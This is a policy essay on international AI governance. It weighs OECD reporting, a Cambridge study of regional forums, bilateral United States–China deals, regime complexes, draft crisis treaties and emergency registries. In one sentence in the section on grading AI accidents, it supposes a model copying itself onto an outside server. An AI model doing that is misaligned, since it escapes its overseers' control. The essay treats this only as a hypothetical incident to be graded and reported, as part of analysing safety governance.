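In February 2025 the OECD opened a reporting scheme to show how developers follow the G7 code. Companies answer the same questions about how they find risks, secure their models and handle incidents, and the OECD publishes the answers. Twenty organisations reported in the first round that spring, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, but none of the leading Chinese developers did. Nobody audits the answers, and a company that stays out faces no penalty.

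Asking companies the same questions makes them easier to compare, and a regulator can later turn the questions into legal duties. But the answers contain only what a company chooses to disclose, which was less than the AI Office wanted to know about the summer's break-ins.

The OECD also provides the best example of rivals accepting a text that a like-minded group wrote first. It adopted principles for trustworthy AI in May 2019. A month later, G20 leaders, including Trump and Xi, welcomed principles drawn from them. Turobov (2026) notes in *Beyond the AI arms race* that by 2024 the OECD principles had become a common reference for national strategies. They were easy to agree on because they were non-binding and required neither the United States nor China to change what its companies or armies were doing.

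### Do different rules do the same job?

Turobov, Coyle and Harding (2025), in *Pragmatic pluralism*, a study from the University of Cambridge, make the broadest case for smaller forums. They collected 327 policy documents and press releases from 2015 to 2024:

| Forum | Documents | Includes the United States and China? |
|---|---|---|
| APEC, a group of Asia-Pacific economies | 72 | Both |
| ASEAN | 85 | Neither |
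| African Union | 99 | Neither |
| G20 | 71 | Both |

Researchers used a language model to help label the themes in each document, and they checked the quotations and developed the themes by hand. They counted a theme as significant for a forum if it appeared at least eight times in that forum's documents. Ten themes, including the digital economy, education, gender equality and climate policy, met this threshold in all four forums.

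Turobov and colleagues conclude that the forums agree on what AI governance should achieve and differ mainly on how. They call this "functional equivalence", meaning that different rules serve the same purpose. To reduce algorithmic bias, for example, APEC favours trials under a regulator's supervision, ASEAN recommends safeguards when companies deploy a system, the African Union wants to close the social gaps behind the bias, and the G20 calls for more varied training data.

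A European regulator who cares about fair lending should ask whether a Singaporean audit prevents unfair loan refusals, rather than whether Singapore has copied European law. The same reasoning could help the United States and China accept each other's safety tests without adopting identical ones.

But Turobov and colleagues count priorities and do not measure outcomes, so their study does not show that the four approaches achieve the same results. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two regions want to stop banks' software from wrongly refusing loans to women. Audits in the first region reduce wrongful refusals from 20% to 10%, while better training data in the second reduces them from 20% to 19%. The study would record a shared priority because both regions' documents mention bias, even though the first region's reduction is ten times as large. The university's own summary, the Bennett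 School of Public Policy's *Global majority is building international AI governance through cooperation, not competition* (2025), nevertheless describes an approach that "achieves equivalent AI safety and accountability outcomes".

The study also sometimes presents advice as law. For example, it describes ASEAN as "mandating" safeguards, but the sentence it quotes from ASEAN's guide says only what companies "should" do.

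Turobov and colleagues find that ASEAN and the African Union want to keep control of data, whereas APEC and the G20 want data to cross borders freely. They attribute this to differences in the members' economic positions. But seven ASEAN members also belong to APEC. If the same governments support data control in one forum and free movement in the other, the forums' documents are a weak guide to what those governments will do.

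The study's evidence cannot support the title of one of its chapters, "Regional governance outperforms universal frameworks", because the sample contains no universal forum. The sample also includes the G20, which is not regional. Turobov later added documents from bodies including the United Nations and the World Trade Organization, for a total of 1,041 documents. The worldwide bodies shared the same broad priorities, which makes regional forums look less distinctive.

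Turobov argues that this convergence will survive changes of government because it came from shared problems and not from negotiation. That may be true, but then the forums did not cause the convergence, so it is not evidence of depth.

The choice of themes matters most for rivalry over frontier AI. The study had a separate category for AI risks, but it is not among the ten themes that all four forums share or the five more that three of them share. The forums may cooperate well on literacy or flood prediction, as Turobov and colleagues recommend, without discussing what the United States and China would have to give up.

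### Can a region without frontier developers limit them?

None of the regions discussed here has a company on par with the leading American labs, so none can limit frontier AI just by regulating its own developers. They can influence those labs in other ways, because the labs need foreign customers, data centres and chips.

The Netherlands, an EU member, is home to ASML, the only maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines. Malaysia has a growing data centre industry and lies on a suspected smuggling route for AI chips. In July 2025 it began requiring permits to export American AI chips. A group of such countries could demand safety rules in return for access to what they control.

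So far, governments have mostly used these powers individually and on behalf of one rival. Dutch restrictions on chipmaking machines and Malaysia's permits both followed American pressure, and both limit China's access to compute. Neither requires American developers to do anything. A region that used its position to restrain both the United States and China would risk retaliation from both, which ASEAN has carefully avoided.

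### Are voluntary rules worth having?

Most regional texts are voluntary, but Turobov and colleagues argue that they can still be useful. A country without trained staff cannot carry out complex safety checks, whatever the law requires, so teaching officials and companies may achieve more than threatening them. The EU's experience partly supports this. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of its 27 members had told the Commission which office would be their contact point for supervising AI, according to Yicai.

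Voluntary texts can also help lead to laws. Vietnam, which had endorsed ASEAN's guide, passed an AI law in December 2025, although it might have done so without the guide.

Training enables countries that want to comply to do so, but it does nothing about a developer or government that could comply and prefers not to, which is the usual difficulty with frontier AI. Turobov and colleagues also claim that regional frameworks have high implementation rates, but they don't report any.

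### Which faults do regional bodies share?

Compared with the faults that critics find in global bodies, the smaller groups do unevenly:

| Fault | EU | Council of Europe | ASEAN and African Union | G7 and OECD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One government can block a decision | Not for laws such as the AI Act | Negotiators seek consensus | In ASEAN, yes; the African Union can vote | Yes |
| Nobody can penalise a breach | The Commission can | Yes | Yes, for their AI texts | Yes |
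| A frontier power is missing | Both, but the law covers their companies' sales in Europe | China | Both | China |
| Military AI is exempt | Yes | Yes | The guide covers commercial AI; the strategy sets no limits | The code sets no military limits |

Only the EU has both avoided the veto and set penalties, but it has few staff and exempts military AI. The other groups mostly follow the pattern of the world summits, where governments agree quickly when a text requires little of them. Smaller membership helps, as it did in the treaties that Poirier and Hoffman studied, but it does not make governments willing to accept sacrifices.

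The EU could do more because its members had spent decades giving common institutions power over trade, competition and consumer safety before anyone proposed an AI law. They had also accepted majority votes and a court that could overrule them. Neither the United States nor China would let other governments outvote it on frontier AI.

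## How each argument chooses between global, regional and bilateral agreements

People who expect rivals to cooperate disagree about whether to start with a global agreement or one between the United States and China. Among those who expect institutions to fail, some turn to regional rules, some prepare for a crisis, and some rely on national law. The right choice depends largely on the problem. A country can keep unsafe medical software out of its hospitals whatever its neighbours do, but a limit on training frontier models could collapse if one well-equipped country stayed out.

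### Shared incentives: everyone, or just two?

If AI endangers every country, it seems natural for every country to take part in governing it. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* reports a joint statement by Chinese and Western scientists, who called for an international body to bring national AI safety authorities together and eventually help audit safety rules. A public good here is something that benefits everybody and one country can use without leaving less for the others.

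The same reasoning can support a deal between Washington and Beijing alone. Most other governments control no frontier models, so including them all would complicate the bargaining without bringing much more of the technology under control. Xiao's and Werbach's proposals are mostly bilateral. In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, Western and Chinese researchers call for broad cooperation but warn that it must not dilute the responsibility of the states and companies that build the most capable systems.

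A deal between two powers may look illegitimate to other countries. At the launch of the Chinese-led World AI Cooperation Organization in July, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). The two powers may also struggle to enforce their deal, because Malaysia and the Netherlands might not help with a limit on chips that they had no part in writing.

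### Institutional failure: regional rules, crisis plans or national law

People who think world bodies fail because too many governments have to agree will prefer smaller bodies. The Bennett School of Public Policy emphasises that the four regional forums in the Cambridge study represent 62% of the world's economy, but this is less impressive than it sounds because the United States and China belong to two of them. If world bodies fail because those two countries do not want limits, regional forums will not limit them either. Governments can then prepare for when the two countries change their minds, or protect themselves at home.

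Wilkinson and colleagues at Chatham House want governments to draft treaties now for use after a disaster. Each draft would settle the essentials, including its scope, the main duties and roughly how members would handle breaches. The rest would come in separable parts, so that governments could adopt the clauses on biological weapons, say, without those on finance. Officials would also agree on "red lines" that trigger a prepared response when crossed.

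These drafts would be much more useful if American and Chinese officials had already agreed on most of the wording, yet the same paper calls binding coordination nearly impossible. It suggests separating drafting from approval, since helping to write a text does not commit a government to it. That seems workable, but it would require officials from rival governments to work together patiently in calm times, which is closer to what the argument from shared incentives predicts.

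Leicht also wants proposals "in the drawer", but expects many small agreements instead of one large one. Four kinds of event might prompt them:

- criminals or terrorists use AI in ways that threaten whole states
- a very powerful system spreads to a reckless government
- the AI race becomes too expensive for the countries leading it
- economic disruption drives mass migration

Leaders would probably negotiate in a hurry, with little expert advice, so Leicht recommends short proposals that still work if governments accept only half of them. Leicht cites the Treaty of Versailles of 1919 as a warning, because anger at Germany mattered more there than expert advice. To avoid a repeat, Leicht wants countries that often host negotiations, such as Switzerland and Qatar, to learn about AI beforehand.

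In a later interview, *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything*, Leicht urges countries without frontier AI to band together and build their own models. This would make them less dependent on Washington and Beijing, but it would also add another party to any future agreement to limit training.

The Council on Foreign Relations' *Fragmentation in AI Governance Is the New Normal. Time to Embrace It* argues that countries will have incompatible rules and that this is not a failure. It predicts that the important decisions will come from the banks, hospitals and city governments that use AI. This is reasonable for a credit-scoring system. But the article sets aside chips and data centres, so it gives no reason to accept fragmentation in the rules for training frontier models.

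Acting alone also has drawbacks. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), companies can move to countries with looser rules, and conflicting national standards can make safety measures less effective. The report also lists drawbacks of coordinating, such as giving up some sovereignty and freedom to experiment, and spending years on negotiation.

### One central body or many?

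*Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020), written before the current AI boom, uses the history of other treaties to examine whether one organisation should govern AI. Trade has such a body in the World Trade Organization (WTO), while environmental policy has hundreds of separate agreements.

A central body can have more authority than several separate ones. The WTO, for example, became so powerful that negotiators of environmental treaties avoided trade measures for fear of breaking its rules. Separate bodies can also work against each other, as when the Montreal Protocol at first encouraged coolants that warm the climate. Finally, a single organisation is cheaper for small countries, which cannot afford to send experts to a dozen meetings.

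But central bodies tend to be slow. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree to cut tariffs by 26%. The round of trade talks that began in 1986 involved 125 parties and took 91 months to reach a 38% cut. The number of countries explains only part of the difference, because the later talks also covered services, farming and patents. Still, seven and a half years is a very long time in AI, given that ChatGPT was first released only four years ago.

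Central bodies must also choose between wide membership and strict rules. Negotiators removed most of the legal obligations from the Paris Agreement on climate change so that the United States could join without a Senate vote, but the United States later left anyway.

When several bodies cover the same subject, governments and companies can take an issue to whichever one suits them, which scholars call forum shopping. Rich countries used it to protect patents and copyright. They resisted a UN trade body where poorer countries had pressed their case, and moved the subject first to a specialised agency and then to the WTO. Cihon and colleagues note that those who succeed at this have usually been powerful states, above all the United States. But campaigners against landmines also changed forums, and got a treaty that the major military powers could not block. Forum shopping therefore helps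 whoever has a better alternative, which in AI is usually the leading companies and their home governments.

Cihon and colleagues see a badly designed central body as the greatest danger, calling it "a fate worse than fragmentation". Governments could point to it as proof that they were acting, and it would take up money and attention that a better body needed. Its founders could reduce this risk by giving its rules an end date, requiring regular renegotiation, or building it in parts that members can replace separately.

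Cihon and colleagues admit that structure may be the wrong thing to argue about, because the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund owe their strength partly to American backing. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026), a review of a later book by Maas, makes a similar criticism. It argues that nobody can separate the design of institutions from the distribution of power, and that Maas's advice about what "we" should do hides the differences between states, international bodies and companies. This objection is serious when there are two rivals, since a design that suits Washington because it preserves the American lead will not suit Beijing.

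### Making a regime complex work

AI already has a large regime complex. Guey and colleagues cite a survey of more than a hundred institutions, most based in Europe and many doing similar work. Patrick and Klein argue in the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that this arrangement lets governments work on several problems at once, choose different members for each, and start before anyone has ratified a treaty. The drawbacks are that nobody is responsible for filling the gaps and that dissatisfied countries can set up rival bodies.

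Patrick and Klein suggest that the UN could set minimum standards while groups such as the G7 adopt stricter ones and later invite others to join. Their best precedent is the Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 founded in 1989 to fight money laundering. It publishes lists of countries with weak controls, and banks tend to do less business with those countries. The UN Security Council has accepted the task force's standards, and China joined in 2007.

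Roberts and colleagues also prefer a stronger regime complex to a new central body. They want existing bodies to share information, agree on who does what, and work towards goals set by a common group of experts. The G20, which includes China, could ask the OECD to do some of the expert work, as it has on tax. Their model is climate policy after the failed Copenhagen summit of 2009, when governments stopped relying on a single comprehensive agreement and encouraged cities and companies to act as well.

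They reject an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency partly because AI lacks the physical bottlenecks of nuclear material. That is true of most AI products but much less so of frontier training, which depends on chips from a handful of suppliers. Their other reasons are stronger. The agency was founded in 1957 but gained its main powers only after the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty. Governments also agreed at the time that nuclear weapons could destroy them all, and they do not yet agree that AI could.

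Better coordination between institutions can remove duplicate standards, but it cannot get a government to accept a limit that it thinks would make it lose the race. *High vs. Low AGI* (2025) therefore separates commercial AI from the most strategic systems. A system of overlapping institutions describes the governance of commercial AI fairly well, but rival blocs develop the most strategic systems, and each bloc has its own armies, intelligence partners and chip policies. The two categories overlap, since the same model may write advertisements and find software flaws, but the distinction helps explain why a forum can work for products and fail for frontier training.

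### Five problems, five answers

A government choosing a forum needs to know whether the countries outside it could spoil the result. AI Impacts (2016) sorts global public goods by what it takes to supply them. One capable country could deflect an asteroid for everyone, but preventing the spread of nuclear weapons requires restraint from every country that could build them. AI governance includes problems of both kinds.

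| Problem | Who must join | Can one outsider undo the result? | Checking needed | Forum if shared incentives is right | Forum if institutional failure is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning of accidents | At first, the United States and China | No, but others may get no warning of its accidents | Little | Two-country channel, later open to others | Two-country channel, mainly for crises |
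| Limits on frontier training | The United States, China and the chip suppliers | Yes, if it can get enough chips | A great deal | Two-country deal that others then join | None now; a draft treaty for later |
| Misuse by criminals or terrorists | Every state where companies build highly capable models | Yes, if it lets a company publish dangerous weights | Moderate | Two-country rules on releasing models, then worldwide ones | National defences and like-minded groups |
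| Rules for products on sale | States that want to share a market | No | Ordinary product testing | Worldwide standards | Regional or national law |
| Access for poorer countries | At least one supplier and the recipients | Not the access, but perhaps its safety conditions | Little, unless access has conditions | Worldwide fund | Competing offers from rival suppliers |

The two arguments lead to nearly the same recommendation on how rival powers should warn each other of accidents. Wilkinson and colleagues, who doubt that deeper cooperation is possible, want private lines between decision-makers, like the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow. The remaining disagreement is whether governments would use a channel for reporting incidents before a disaster forced them to.

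Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, explains that AI companies' safety policies concentrate on preventing harm and include little about how different organisations would respond together if prevention failed. A channel alone would not fill this gap. Mengesha proposes a registry, run by a public authority, in which developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies record what they would do in specific emergencies. The authority would look for conflicts between the plans, such as a developer planning to shut down a faulty model that hospitals planned to rely on during the same emergency. Companies could also post a bond and lose it if they failed to act as promised.

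The United States and China have no authority above them to run such a registry, and neither would show the other all its emergency plans. But each could keep its own registry and exchange the parts about notification. A common severity scale would also help. Nuclear regulators rate events from one to seven, so a foreign official knows at once roughly how bad a "level five" is. AI accidents are harder to grade, since a model that has copied itself onto an outside server may have done no harm yet.

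The two arguments are furthest apart on limits on frontier training, though neither gives a reason to begin with a conference of 190 states. One possible route is to start with a coalition. In a post on the forum LessWrong, eva b proposes that members stop exporting AI hardware and software to non-members, refuse to buy their AI services, and gradually increase the penalties up to full economic isolation. This would address the problem of outsiders only if the coalition included both the United States and China. Without China, it would look like the existing American export controls, and Patrick and Klein point out that it is hard to deprive China of chips while also giving it a reason to behave responsibly. A coalition without the United States would leave out most of the world's compute.

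To prevent misuse by criminals or terrorists, a small group of countries could start, as the Financial Action Task Force did, provided that rivals could join later. Chatham House's comment *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (June 2026) describes the alarm over Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking skills, as an opportunity for middle powers to coordinate. They already share information about AI risks through the network of testing institutes, but that network was not designed for political decisions. Such a group could fix software and warn its members faster, but it could not stop an American or Chinese company from publishing the weights of a dangerous model. That would still require a deal between the United States and China.

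For products on sale, both arguments can accept regional or national laws that use compatible tests. Under mutual recognition, one country accepts another's test results without copying its law. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) expects countries that are good at this to gain influence over everyone's rules, which gives them a selfish reason to cooperate but may also make rivals wary. Brookings' *Network architecture for global AI policy* adds that poorer countries need more say in the bodies that write the standards.

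*Access for poorer countries.* Patrick and Klein compare two models. Gavi, a vaccine partnership founded in 2000, helps poorer countries buy vaccines and leaves their health ministries to run the programmes. The Non-Proliferation Treaty offers civilian nuclear technology only to countries that accept safeguards. The treaty's conditions held partly because the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted them, so buyers could not get the technology elsewhere without them.

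That is not true of AI. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an American system is worth 10 to a country, but its safety conditions reduce that value by 3. If a Chinese system is worth 8 and has no conditions, the country will choose it, and the American conditions will protect nobody. The country would accept the conditions only if they reduced the value by less than 2, or if both suppliers imposed them. Rivalry may therefore widen access while weakening safeguards. Both arguments allow for wider access, but only the argument from shared incentives gives a reason to expect common conditions.

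### Could regional rules block global ones?

Regional rules create habits and interests that a later global rule threatens, because companies have spent money to comply with them and officials have built careers on them. Rivals can also respond by forming their own groups. Patrick and Klein warned in 2024 that a Western club on AI standards might lead the BRICS countries, which include China and Russia, to form their own. China has since founded the World AI Cooperation Organization, though it gives other reasons.

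The history of trade is somewhat reassuring. Cihon and colleagues describe how the 1947 trade agreement and many smaller ones came together in the WTO, though this took decades. They overstate the merger, because regional trade agreements have multiplied since the WTO opened. A fairer reading is that regional and global rules can coexist if the global body sets a minimum that regional rules may exceed.

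Whether blocking matters depends on how soon a global rule would otherwise come. Suppose a regional rule is worth 3 a year, a global one is worth 10 a year, and the global one replaces the regional one when it arrives. Over ten years:

| When the global rule would start | Value of waiting for it | Value of starting with a regional rule that delays it by two years |
|---|---|---|
| Year 4 | 70 | 65 |
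| Year 8 | 30 | 37 |

Governments should avoid anything that might delay the global rule if it is close, but start regionally if it is far away. Starting regionally would then lose them nothing over the decade, even if the regional rule blocked the global one completely, because ten years at 3 is also worth 30. No worldwide limit on frontier AI is close, so the objection is weak at present. It is stronger for technical tests, where engineers might agree on a common method within a few years and a regional method could delay that agreement.

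The example assumes that the regional rule does some good by itself, as a European law on product safety does. A European cap on training would do very little if developers trained their models elsewhere.

### The risks of waiting

Governments that hold out for a worldwide agreement may end up with nothing, as supporters of a ban on autonomous weapons have found after more than a decade of talks. Governments can reduce this risk by negotiating in smaller forums in the meantime and writing the rules so that other countries can join.

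Waiting for a crisis is riskier. A draft treaty written in 2026 might contain a compute threshold that better algorithms have made useless by 2029, so somebody would have to keep revising it. Washington and Beijing might also dispute the cause of the crisis and blame each other, as they did over COVID-19. Worst of all, the crisis that persuades governments to act could do damage they cannot repair. Mengesha argues for much better preparation but still thinks prevention deserves priority against dangers on that scale.

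Chatham House and Leicht expect a crisis and think governments will respond better if they have a draft agreement ready. That justifies preparing one, but not delaying the warnings, tests and domestic laws that governments could adopt now. The weakness of a bilateral agreement is that it can collapse when relations between the two countries do. The duties most likely to survive are those that each government has also written into its own law, such as a requirement that companies report serious accidents.
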